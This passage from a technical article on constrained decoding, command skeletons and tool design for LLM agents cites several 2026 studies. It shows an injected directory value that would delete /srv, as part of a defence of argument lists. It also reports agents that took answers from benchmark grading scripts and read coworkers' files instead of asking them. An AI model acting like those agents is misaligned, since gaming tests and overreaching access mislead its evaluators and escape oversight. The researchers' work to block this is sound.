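To test a token, the software runs its characters through the automaton. The token `+7` passes through the state "after the sign" and ends in the state "in the number", so it is allowed. The token `7+` fails at its second character.

A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, so it can't match brackets that may be nested to any depth. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They wrote their constraints as regular expressions, a notation for the patterns a finite automaton can match, but some of the data structures they had to describe could contain others of the same type, so they limited the nesting to three levels.

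Unlimited nesting takes a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, and a parser with a stack. The parser adds an entry to the stack whenever a container opens and removes the top entry when one closes. In JSON, braces enclose an object and square brackets enclose a list:

| Output so far | Stack | Closing mark allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `{"a": [` | object, list | `]` |
| `{"a": [{"b": 2` | object, list, object | `}` |
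| `{"a": [{"b": 2}` | object, list | `]` |
| `{"a": [{"b": 2}]` | object | `}` |
| `{"a": [{"b": 2}]}` | empty | none |

Once the stack is empty, the output can only end (or continue with spaces).

The parser may also have to track several possible readings of the text. After `find /var/log/app -m`, the option could still be `-mtime`, `-mmin` or `-maxdepth`. An Earley parser tracks these readings by listing every rule that the text partly matches and where each match began. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) switched to this method in *XGrammar-2* because the number of states in their earlier parser could grow exponentially when a grammar allowed many readings.

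### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

A grammar describes characters and symbols, such as the command name `xargs`, but the model writes tokens, whose boundaries differ from those of the grammar's symbols. In NVIDIA's `xargs` example from the first section, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct scored a newline highest as the next token after the pipe.

NVIDIA then applied a grammar that contained `cat`, `xargs` and the pipe. Only 37 tokens in the vocabulary remained legal, and these scored highest:

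| Next token | Logit |
|---|---|
| space + `x` | 16.14 |
| tab | 9.64 |
| `x` | 8.58 |
| space + `cat` | 7.36 |
| space + `c` | 5.23 |

Four of the model's original top five tokens have gone. The newline is illegal because this grammar requires a command after a pipe, and `xt` is illegal because neither command begins with those letters. (Bash itself would accept the newline and look for the rest of the pipeline on the next line, so the grammar is stricter than the shell.)

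Without the grammar, the space-plus-`x` token had a probability of at most about 23%. Its logit is 16.14 with or without the grammar, but the next-highest legal token is the tab, whose logit is 6.5 lower, so space-plus-`x` is now about 660 times as likely as the tab. Even if all 32 legal tokens outside the table scored as high as the fifth token in it, the probability of space-plus-`x` would be at least 99.7%.

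The token consists of a space and the first letter of `xargs`, so the parser has to stop partway through a symbol and record that only `args`, or a shorter piece such as `a`, can follow.

A single token can also close several containers at once. For example, `}]}` closes three, so the software must check the stack of open containers as well as the current rule to tell whether the token is legal.

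Checking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at every step would be slow, so XGrammar, the predecessor of XGrammar-2, checks most of the tokens in advance. For each point in the grammar, it sorts the tokens into those that always fit, those that never fit and those that depend on the context. During generation it checks only the last group.

Such optimisations greatly affect speed. The prototype by Maninger and colleagues slowed one model from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. With XGrammar-2, Li and colleagues measured a delay of at most 6% compared with unconstrained generation. They also cut the time to prepare a grammar from over a second to about 10 milliseconds, which matters when the set of tools changes with every request.

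The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way, such as `+7` or `+` followed by `7`. A grammar normally allows both splits, even if one was rare in the model's training data, which is one way constraints can lower accuracy.

### Why the guarantee fails when the output is cut off

At each step, the mask ensures only that the text so far is the beginning of some valid output. The output is valid if the model stops where the grammar allows it to end. If the model hits a length limit first, the output is incomplete, like JSON without its closing braces.

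OpenAI lists this as one of two cases in which its schema feature can return output that doesn't fit the schema. The other is a safety refusal, which appears in a separate field. In OpenAI's older JSON mode, if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write spaces until it reaches the limit, since JSON allows any number of them.

Unfinished outputs were common in the web-API study by Maninger and colleagues. With constraints on, 23 models each wrote 395 requests, and 1,817 of the 9,085 outputs didn't run. Adding up the causes in the study's tables gives:

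| Cause | Outputs |
|---|---|
| no complete request | 879 |
| error when the code ran | 684 |
| search for a legal token took too long | 218 |
| no legal token left | 36 |

The last cause can occur when a checker only approximates the grammar and allows a token that can't lead to a valid output. A checker that followed step 2 exactly would never allow such a token. The constraints were also too loose in places. Regular expressions, for example, can't check that parentheses balance, which may explain some of the errors in the second row.

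Truncation is more dangerous in shell commands than in JSON. A program that receives half a JSON object will fail to parse it, but half a shell command may still be valid. If the model was going to write `rm -r /srv/data/run-17` and the output stops one character early, the shell deletes `run-1`. Software that runs a model's commands should therefore check why generation stopped, which OpenAI's API reports along with the output.

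### From PICARD to strict modes

PICARD, which Torsten Scholak and colleagues published in 2021, parsed SQL database queries as the model wrote them. It could use the database's schema as well as the rules of SQL. In 2023, Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described Outlines, which uses finite automata and stores some of the results for reuse. Hugging Face's *Guidance* describes how the company built Outlines into its software for serving open models. XGrammar followed in 2024, using a stack and precomputed masks.

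OpenAI added schema enforcement to its API in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that the new version of GPT-4o matched the schema in 100% of the company's tests, compared with less than 40% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* notes that the API supported only part of the JSON Schema language at first.

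Developers can still use only a subset, but it now includes many restrictions on values. OpenAI's current documentation lists minimum and maximum numbers, fixed sets of options, limits on the length of lists, formats such as dates and email addresses, and regular expressions for strings. In the `archive_files` function from the first section, a developer could require that `output` starts with `/backup/` and ends with `.tar.gz`. This would rule out a path that breaks off at `.tar`, but not a misspelt file name.

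A schema can have up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. It has to mark every field as required and forbid any fields it doesn't list. To make a field optional, the developer also allows the value `null`, which the model must write explicitly to leave the field empty. The model generates the fields in the order the schema lists them, so the developer controls which values it generates first.

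For tool calls, this feature is called strict mode, and OpenAI recommends always switching it on. Without it, the model still receives the schema, but its calls may not match it. Strict mode doesn't apply when a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn.

OpenAI also warns that the model may make up values to fill the schema if the user's input is unrelated to it. A model that must return a directory and a pattern will return both even when the user asks about the weather, unless the developer has provided an output for requests that don't fit.

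A JSON schema does little to restrict a shell command inside a string, but OpenAI's custom tools take free text instead of JSON, and a developer can attach a grammar to restrict that text. An example in *custom_tool*, from the documentation for the popular agent-building toolkit LangChain, limits what GPT-5 can send to the tool to sums and products of whole numbers. Its grammar is written in Lark, the notation NVIDIA used for Bash. In principle, a developer could write a similar grammar for `find` and `tar` commands.

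### Function calls

Li and colleagues measured how much schema enforcement helps on the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. They used four open models from 2024:

| Model | Calls that fit the schema, before and after | Correct calls, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.07%, 100% | 6.07%, 32.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.70%, 100% | 33.12%, 77.75% |
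| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.95%, 100% | 59.48%, 80.93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.94%, 100% | 45.60%, 86.41% |

The 100% applies to outputs in which the model made a call. XGrammar-2 can let a model write ordinary text and enforce a function's schema only after the model produces the marker that opens a call to that function. The model still selects which function to call, if any.

Without constraints, nearly half of the 70B model's calls didn't fit the schema, and it therefore did worse than the 8B model. With constraints it did best, so most of its invalid calls evidently had the right function and arguments in the wrong form. Constraints increased the 1B model's valid calls the most, but two thirds of its calls were still wrong.

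The newly valid calls seem to have been less reliable than the others. Before the change, 89% of the 8B model's valid calls were correct. If all of those correct calls stayed correct, only about 65% of the calls the constraint repaired were correct. A model's predictions of the content may well be less confident when it gets the format wrong.

These gains are much larger than those Singh and colleagues found when they enforced a schema on stronger models, whose outputs mostly already matched the schema.

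### Requests to web services

A July 2026 study by Maninger and colleagues shows in more detail which errors go away. The models tested had to complete a line of JavaScript that sends a request to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets or Slack. Each service publishes a machine-readable specification of its endpoints (web addresses, each combined with a method such as GET or POST) and the arguments each one takes. The researchers wrote software that turns a specification into constraints.

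The model's choices narrow as it writes the command. After the method, it can write only an address that accepts that method. After the address, it can write only that address's arguments, each with a value of the right type. It can't give an argument twice, and it can't close the list until it has supplied every required argument.

The models were older open ones, such as StarCoder, Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, in versions trained to continue text and not to follow instructions. In the harder version of the task, the model also had to choose the endpoint. Seven of the models produced no working code at all without constraints. For 16 others, the study's tables give these averages:

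| Outcome | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| right endpoint | 38% | 45% |
| real endpoint, but the wrong one | 22% | 36% |
| endpoint that doesn't exist | 31% | 0% |
| code that didn't run | 8% | 19% |

Nonexistent endpoints disappeared, as the method guarantees, but the share of correct endpoints rose by only 7 percentage points. Far more outputs shifted to real but wrong endpoints or to code that didn't run. A real but wrong endpoint can be worse for a user than an invented one, because a service rejects a request to an address that doesn't exist but may carry out a request to the wrong one.

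Even so, the share of fully correct requests from these 16 models rose from 12% to 32%, because the constraints also improved the arguments. The easier version of the task shows this more clearly, since it supplied the right endpoint. These are averages for 23 models, counting only code that ran:

| Error | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| argument that the endpoint doesn't accept | 18% | 0% |
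| missing argument | 37% | 3% |
| accepted but unnecessary argument | 5% | 8% |
| wrong value for a correctly named argument | 10% | 7% |

The constraints could remove the first error entirely and most of the second, because the specification lists which arguments exist and which are required. It doesn't indicate when a particular request has no use for an optional argument, and models added slightly more unnecessary ones. Most wrong values also have the right type, and the software didn't enforce ranges or formats. Some limits weren't in the machine-readable part of the specification. For instance, Google Calendar's maximum of 250 entries per page appears only in the written description.

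The second column makes the constrained outputs look slightly better than they were, because it leaves out outputs that didn't run, which made up 15% of the constrained outputs and 2% of the others. Counting those outputs, the share of missing arguments fell from 38% to 20%. The researchers suspect that the constraints distorted the models' probabilities, which would also explain why more outputs failed to run.

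When the endpoint was supplied, constraints raised the share of fully correct requests from 26% to 57%. Constrained Code Llama 70B reached 72%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o, which ran without constraints because the software requires access to a model's logits. When the models had to choose the endpoint themselves, GPT-4o led Code Llama 70B by 58% to 50%.

The study also included 28 tasks built from real code on GitHub. The gains on these tasks were smaller, probably because the models had seen many similar requests in training. Six of the 23 models got worse on the harder version.

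### Bash commands

NVIDIA's experiment is the most direct test of grammars on shell commands. Writing a grammar by hand for every utility would take too long, so the researchers built a tool that generates one from the utility's help text. Their example for `grep` starts with this rule:

```
start: "grep" (WS grep_opt){0,8} WS WORD (WS PATH){0,5}
```

`WS` stands for white space. A command therefore consists of the word `grep`, up to eight options, a search pattern and up to five paths. Other rules list the options and the kind of value each one takes, such as digits after `-m`.

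A utility's help text doesn't cover everything the shell does, so the grammar in the example makes two errors. It rejects the valid command `grep -E '(error|warning)' app.log` because it doesn't allow spaces, parentheses or pipes in the pattern, even inside quotation marks. It also treats a quotation mark as an ordinary character, so it accepts `grep 'ERROR app.log`, which has an unclosed quotation mark.

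The researchers gave 299 tasks to 13 small models, from 360 million to about 4 billion parameters. They compared ordinary generation with a procedure they call constrained retry. The model first wrote a command under the grammar, and a separate parser for Bash checked it. If the parser found a syntax error, the model saw the error message and tried again without the grammar. These were the shares of tasks that passed:

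| Model | Ordinary generation | Constrained retry | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.7% | 59.2% | 42.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 29.4% | 57.2% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 44.5% | 68.6% | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 66.9% | 14.0 |
| gemma-3n-E2B-it | 63.5% | 75.9% | 12.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.2% | 78.9% | 9.7 |
| gemma-4-E2B-it | 71.2% | 80.6% | 9.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 80.9% | 88.3% | 7.4 |
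| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 75.3% | 81.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6% | 76.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.3% | 82.6% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.3% | 86.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 74.6% | 75.6% | 1.0 |

The mean rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. Every model improved, but most of the stronger ones gained only a few points.

Across the 3,887 pairs of results, constrained retry fixed 676 of the 1,458 failures (46%) and turned 181 of the 2,429 passes (7%) into failures. If these two rates held for every model, a stronger model would gain less, because it has fewer failures to fix and more passes to lose, and one that already passed about 86% of the tasks would gain nothing. The table shows that the rates varied between models, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that grammars like these would do little for a model much stronger than the ones tested.

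NVIDIA attributes the lost passes to two causes. Some tasks have several good solutions, and the grammar pushed the model away from the one it would otherwise have written. In other cases, the grammar was incomplete and blocked a correct command, as the grammar in the `grep` example would.

The benefit also depended on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Ordinary generation | Constrained retry |
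|---|---|---|---|
| simple input and output | 57 | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| filtering and transforming text | 65 | 55.1% | 72.5% |
| gathering information and acting on it | 139 | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| loops, chained commands and background jobs | 38 | 69.4% | 69.0% |

The last group needs grammars for several commands, joined by the shell's own syntax. NVIDIA found that these combined grammars were either too strict or too loose to help.

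The gains can't be attributed to the grammar alone, because only the constrained models got a syntax check and a second attempt. NVIDIA doesn't report how many tasks passed on the second attempt. A third condition, with the check and second attempt but no grammar, would have separated the two effects.

The choice of grammar may also have helped. In the `xargs` example, the request mentions `xargs` and `rm` but not `cat`, while the grammar contained `cat` and `xargs`, the utilities that start the two halves of the reference answer. NVIDIA doesn't explain how it chose the commands for each task. If it drew on the reference answers, the grammar supplied utility names from the solution, and Westenfelder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was weakest on utility names.

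Some of the help clearly came from the syntax, though. When SmolLM2-360M-Instruct was asked to encode a file with `openssl`, its highest-scoring token after `openssl` was `2`, which can't begin any subcommand. The grammar blocked that token, the model continued with `base`, and the finished `openssl base64` command encoded the file.

A grammar generated from help text is less useful for a utility like `curl`, which has hundreds of options. It blocks misspelt options but leaves the model with nearly as much choice as before. NVIDIA suggests narrower grammars that contain only the forms a particular model uses reliably, along with safety rules such as a required time limit on network requests. A grammar so narrow that the model chooses only the paths and numbers is very close to a command skeleton.

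## Fixed skeletons with slots for the model to fill

A grammar limits what a model can write next, but the model still has to write every token of the command. With a command skeleton, it writes only the values, and a developer can test the rest before any model uses it. Each request then takes four steps:

1. The model chooses a skeleton from a list.
2. It fills the slots, usually by writing a JSON object that has to fit a schema.
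3. Ordinary code checks the values.
4. The code puts the values into the skeleton and runs the command.

### The running example with four slots

The `find` and `tar` command needs only four values from the request:

```
find DIRECTORY -type f -name PATTERN -mtime +(DAYS-1) -print0 | tar --null -czf ARCHIVE -T -
```

The model's share of the work is the `archive_files` call from the first section, and the code behind that function holds the skeleton. The code can check more than the type of each value:

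| Slot | Type | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| directory | absolute path | exists and, after resolving any `..`, is under `/var/log` |
| pattern | string | contains no slash, since `-name` looks only at the last part of a path |
| days | whole number | is at least 1 |
| archive | absolute path | is under `/backup`, ends in `.tar.gz` and doesn't exist yet |

The user asks for eight days, the model writes 8, and the code subtracts one. The archive check also prevents accidental overwriting, which the original command allowed. But if the model writes `/var/log/api` instead of `/var/log/app` and both directories exist, the wrong path passes every check.

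### Argument lists and shell strings

Pasting values into the skeleton and giving the resulting text to the shell goes wrong when a value contains a character that the shell treats specially. For example, if the directory is `/var/log/my app`, the shell splits the path at the space, and `find` searches `/var/log/my` and `app` instead.

Putting single quotation marks around the slot fixes that case, but not `/var/log/anna's app`, where the apostrophe ends the quotation early. An attacker can exploit the same gap. Suppose the model copies the directory from an email, and the email gives it as

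```
/var/log/app'; rm -r /srv; '
```

The shell would run `find` on `/var/log/app` and then delete `/srv`.

It's safer to leave the shell out. In Python, the skeleton can be two lists of arguments:

```
find = ["find", directory, "-type", "f", "-name", pattern,
        "-mtime", f"+{days - 1}", "-print0"]
tar = ["tar", "--null", "-czf", archive, "-T", "-"]
```

The operating system starts each utility with exactly the arguments in its list. No shell interprets them, so spaces, apostrophes and semicolons have no special meaning, and `*.log` needs no quotation marks to prevent expansion. The code also connects the two utilities itself, so it can check that both succeeded, not just `tar`.

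An argument list doesn't stop a utility from misreading a value, though. If the directory slot contains `-delete`, GNU `find` treats it as an instruction, defaults to the current directory, and deletes everything inside. The check for an absolute path prevents this, because an absolute path starts with a slash.

Sometimes a shell is unavoidable, for instance when the command runs on another machine through SSH, which passes it to a shell there as one string. The code should then quote each value with a library function such as Python's `shlex.quote`.

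### How much a skeleton should help

A skeleton can help in three ways. The model can't get the fixed tokens wrong, because it doesn't write them. It also has fewer choices to make. The remaining choices can be easier too, because filling a slot doesn't require the command's syntax. For example, writing 8 for "eight days" is easier than working out that `find` needs `+7`.

We can roughly estimate the size of the first two effects with the two-rate formula from the second section. Suppose a command has 40 tokens, 6 of which are decision tokens, and the model gets each decision token wrong 2% of the time and each other token wrong 0.2% of the time.

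| What the model has to get right | Calculation | Chance of a correct command |
|---|---|---|
| the whole command | $0.98^6 \times 0.998^{34}$ | 83% |
| six decisions, with the syntax fixed | $0.98^6$ | 89% |
| three decisions, with the other three fixed too | $0.98^3$ | 94% |
| three decisions and the choice of skeleton | $0.98^3 \times 0.99$ | 93% |

The last row assumes a 1% risk of choosing the wrong skeleton. If easier choices also halved the error rate for the three remaining decisions, the result would be 96%.

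Choosing the wrong skeleton too often can cancel the whole gain. In this example, if the model chooses wrongly more than about 6% of the time, it would do better with a grammar that fixes only the syntax. Above 12%, it would do better writing the whole command.

The risk seems lower with a short list. In the study by Bandlamudi and colleagues, the models chose the wrong tool in at most 3% of requests. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) used a separate small model to cut a catalog of 42 tools to about three per task. The small model left out a necessary tool in 3 of 119 tasks.

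### A form instead of a query language

Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested the method on Joern, a program that searches source code for patterns and security flaws. Joern has its own query language, CPGQL, which is rare enough that models have probably seen little of it in training. The study compared three routes from a request in English to a result:

- **Direct:** the model wrote a CPGQL query, with a syntax reference and worked examples in the prompt.
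- **JSON:** the model filled in a JSON form, and handwritten code called a mapper turned the form into a query.
- **Agent:** the model called analysis tools one at a time, for up to ten steps, and then wrote an answer.

The form had five types of query and a small set of fields. One request was to trace how user input reaches the database query in a method called `processOrder`. The model had to choose the data-flow type, name a parameter of `processOrder` as the source and name a call to `execute` as the destination. This required knowing that Java programs usually query a database by calling `execute`, but the model was never shown any CPGQL.

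There were 20 tasks, based on two real Java projects, and each model tried each task three times. On the direct and JSON routes, the model could see error messages and make up to three attempts. An answer was right if it matched the result of a reference query:

| Model | Direct | JSON | Agent | JSON outputs that led to a working query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
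| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | excluded | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 53.3% |

The JSON route scored 15 and 25 percentage points higher than direct queries on the large models, but only 3 and 5 points higher on the small ones. The small models often failed to produce JSON that matched the schema.

At least 98% of the directly written queries also ran, so invalid syntax can't explain the large models' gains. Most of the wrong ones were valid queries for the wrong thing, which means a grammar for CPGQL could have removed very few errors. The form probably helped because it gave the models fewer choices and required no knowledge of how CPGQL works.

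The large models still got more than 40% of the answers wrong, although they filled in the form with no schema errors. The remaining errors must have been in the values and options they chose.

The form also helped much more with some tasks than others. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the share of right answers rose from 33% to 71% on data-flow tasks, where the form has separate fields for the source and the destination. It rose from 52% to 57% on tasks about code structure, and stayed at 44% on tasks that combined the two.

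Constrained decoding would probably help the small models. When their JSON output led to a working query, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right answer 54% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 66% of the time, about as often as the large models. But the outputs that failed may have come from harder tasks, so enforcing the schema might help less than these figures suggest. Narasimhan proposes constrained decoding as future work.

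Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the three repetitions add little because the models ran at a temperature of zero and mostly gave the same answers each time. A 15-point gain equals three tasks. Six of Qwen 2.5 72B's nine additional right answers came from two tasks that it never solved directly but always solved through the form.

A bigger limitation is that Narasimhan wrote both the tasks and the mapper, and the mapper covers every task. The study therefore shows how well models fill in a form that suits the request, but it can't show what happens when no form fits.

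The agent did worst, although it used eight times as many tokens on average as the JSON route. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it solved 6 of the 13 tasks that the JSON route solved at least once, and no others. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which compared the agent's written answer with Joern's raw output. When Narasimhan also accepted partial overlaps, the agent's score with Qwen rose from 25% to 35%. Narasimhan excluded the Llama 70B agent because technical failures spoiled 36 of its 60 runs. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at using tools over many steps, so the agent's low scores are weak evidence about current agents.

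Narasimhan also describes IRIS, an earlier system in which the model does even less. GPT-4 only labels which functions bring in untrusted data and which could do harm with it, and templates turn the labels into queries for CodeQL, another code-analysis tool. IRIS found 55 vulnerabilities in a set of Java programs where CodeQL alone found 27.

### Sketches for database queries

The idea is older than today's language models. In program synthesis, a programmer writes a partial program, known as a sketch, and software finds code for the gaps. Xu, Liu and Song (2017), in *SQLNet*, applied this to SQL queries. Their sketch looked roughly like this:

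```
SELECT [function] [column] WHERE [column] [operator] [value] AND ...
```

The function slot held an operation, such as a sum or a maximum, or stayed empty. The column slots took names from the table, the operator was `=`, `<` or `>`, and the value had to be a piece of text from the user's question.

The conditions "score is 1-0" and "goal is 16" mean the same in either order, but training penalises a model that writes queries from left to right if its order differs from the example's. SQLNet avoids this by predicting which columns belong in the conditions as a set, then choosing an operator and copying a value from the question for each one.

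Each of these choices depends only on the question and the relevant column, so a mistake in one condition can't affect another. But when a language model fills in a JSON form, it writes the fields in order, so a mistake in one field can affect later ones.

On WikiSQL, a large set of questions about Wikipedia tables, SQLNet wrote exactly the reference query 61.5% of the time and got the right result 68.3% of the time. The best earlier system, Seq2SQL, scored 54.0% and 59.4%. The sketch doesn't account for the whole difference, because Seq2SQL already filled in some slots separately, and about 3 points of SQLNet's gain came from a new way of linking columns to words in the question.

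One sketch could cover every query in WikiSQL because each query uses a single table and combines its conditions only with AND. Later systems such as SQLova and HydraNet kept the sketch but used stronger language models to fill it. According to *Natural Language Interfaces to Data* (2022), they performed strongly on WikiSQL when paired with a method that runs candidate queries during generation, though running the queries made them much slower.

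### Narrow tools alongside a shell

No published tests seem to compare a fixed shell skeleton with a freely written command for the same request. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, many of which have tools for common operations such as viewing part of a file or replacing text. These tools work like small skeletons. Each fixes the syntax of an operation that would otherwise take a command such as `sed`, and leaves slots for the path and the text.

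Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave agents 65 bugs to fix, with ten attempts at each. One version of the agent had only a shell, and another had a shell plus four such tools. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models tested, these were the average numbers of errors per attempt:

| Error | Shell only | Shell and tools |
|---|---|---|
| malformed command | 0.96 | 0.01 |
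| edit that broke the program | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| wrong path or other target | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The tools nearly eliminated malformed commands but did not make the model less likely to name the wrong target. Xu and colleagues suggest that the figure in the last row may have risen because the tools reject bad values that a shell command could let through unnoticed.

The share of bugs fixed stayed about the same, but the agent became more consistent. The chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The stronger models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already made few of these errors, and their figures rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

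Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran a similar comparison on three sizes of one model family, plus a model from another developer. The agents worked on 500 issues from GitHub projects and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which take place on the command line:

| Model | GitHub issues, with tools | GitHub issues, shell only | Terminal-Bench, with tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
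|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the tools helped the smallest model most, and the largest did better without them, though on Terminal-Bench only the smallest model's difference was statistically significant. The largest model also cost 30% to 53% less to run with only a shell, because it could combine several operations in one command.

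On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the smallest model's shell-only runs ended after it tried to call a tool that wasn't available, apparently because it had learned in training to expect such tools. Its gain therefore doesn't show that it couldn't write shell commands. Mistral's results also suggest that a model's strength isn't the only factor, since the tools helped it on GitHub issues and possibly hurt it on the command line.

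Even a fairly strong model can make quoting errors. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that operate an Android phone from a command line. GPT-5.3 Codex completed about 49% of the tasks with only a shell. Adding four tools that handled the escaping raised its completion rate by 11.8 points in one agent program and by 14.3 in another. For every other combination of model and agent program tested, including those with Claude models, the rate changed by at most 1.4 points.

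### Requests that no skeleton covers

In all of these experiments, the agent kept its shell. An agent with only the skeletons would have trouble with a request that doesn't fit any of them. Suppose the user wants the usual backup but without the `debug` subdirectory. The four-slot skeleton has no place for that, so a model that must choose a skeleton may pick this one and archive the debug logs as well. The developer can add a slot for directories to leave out. But with each new slot, the model has to make another decision that the skeleton had fixed, and a skeleton with a slot for each of `find`'s options would be little easier to use than `find` itself.

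*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* shows how much gaps in ready-made tools can limit agents. It compared agents that had a terminal with agents that had only ready-made tools, on 729 tasks in three business systems. The tool-based agents solved between 33% and 39% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the terminal agents solved between 73% and 79%.

In one task, two agents had to order an iPad. The tool-based agent found the item in the catalog but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead. The terminal agent made several mistakes with quotation marks and web addresses, but it corrected them and placed the order.

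The researchers used publicly available tool sets without adapting them, so a more careful developer could have closed some of the gaps. The number of tools wasn't the main problem. In ServiceNow, GPT-5.4 had 83 specialised tools and completed 19% of the tasks with them, compared with 77% with a terminal. In ERPNext, it had only seven tools, but these could create, read, change or delete any type of record, and it completed 63% of the tasks with them, compared with 70% with a terminal.

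Mak and colleagues wrote tools for one of their two sets of office tasks themselves, 60 in total, with those tasks in mind. A shell still did better. These are average scores, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Tasks | Model | Tools only | Shell only | Shell and tools | Programs that call the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
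| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 45.1% |
| APEX-Agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% | 40.1% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 37.8% |

Individual tool calls and shell calls succeeded about equally often, 91% to 93% of the time, so badly filled slots don't explain why agents with only the tools scored lower. On TheAgentCompany, agents without a shell mostly failed by leaving work incomplete or running into access problems. Adding the tools to a shell didn't measurably change the scores, which suggests that these two models gain little accuracy from ready-made commands on open-ended work.

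A shell's flexibility also lets agents take unintended shortcuts. While Mak and colleagues were developing the tests, agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read the files of simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers had to block both shortcuts. They recommend a shell where the organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and a fixed set of tools where security or compliance rules require one.

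### Filling the slots from code

Some developers object to the format of tool calls. In *Code Mode*, a post on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai describe turning tools into functions in TypeScript, a common programming language, and asking the model to write code that calls them. They report that agents could then handle more tools, and more complex ones. They guess that this is because models have seen a huge amount of real TypeScript in training but only a few contrived tool calls.

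The functions in such a program are still skeletons with typed slots, but the model fills the slots in code instead of JSON, and can use loops and pass results from one function to the next.

The early evidence for this was limited. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) notes that posts by Cloudflare and Anthropic reported large reductions in token use but no results on coding benchmarks.

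*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) has since compared the two forms on 309 tasks from the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Of 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra tied for the largest gain, with Sol going from 72.2% to 82.8%. But the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%).

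The lower average is due to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which each lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break. The program was inside a shell command, which was itself inside a tool call, and such nesting often causes backslash errors. Without those three models, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

Code is clearly better than JSON when a task needs many similar calls. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote up to 70 JSON calls at once without leaving any out, but it failed every time with 100, while it made all 100 in code. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls in either form, so the limit isn't inherent to JSON.

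The functions in this benchmark only returned their arguments, so Patel and colleagues measured how well models fill slots, not whether they finish a job. On the office tasks in the study by Mak and colleagues, programs that called the tools scored 8 points higher than direct tool calls in one of the four comparisons and about the same or slightly lower in the other three.

Rai tested complete tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Before running the final tests, Rai published the plan for analysing them, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. These were the shares of 119 tasks that each model completed:

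| Model | JSON calls | Code | Code, without descriptions of what the tools return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens, because intermediate results no longer had to pass through the model. Gemma's success rate improved too little to rule out chance.

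The last column shows that typed input slots may not be enough. With JSON calls, the model sees each result before it writes the next call, but in a program it has to write the code that uses a result before the result exists. When Rai removed the short descriptions of what each tool returns, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON calls. A developer who expects models to combine skeletons in code should therefore describe each skeleton's output as carefully as its slots.

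## When constraints make the output worse

Blocking invalid tokens removes outputs that would have failed anyway, but it also changes how often the model produces each of the remaining outputs. This can make a bad output more likely than a good one, even when the grammar is exactly right.

### How masking changes the odds

Suppose a grammar accepts only two outputs, `a b` and `c d`. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to `a` as the first token and 0.4 to `c`. It assigns only 0.05 to `b` after `a`, but 0.9 to `d` after `c`.

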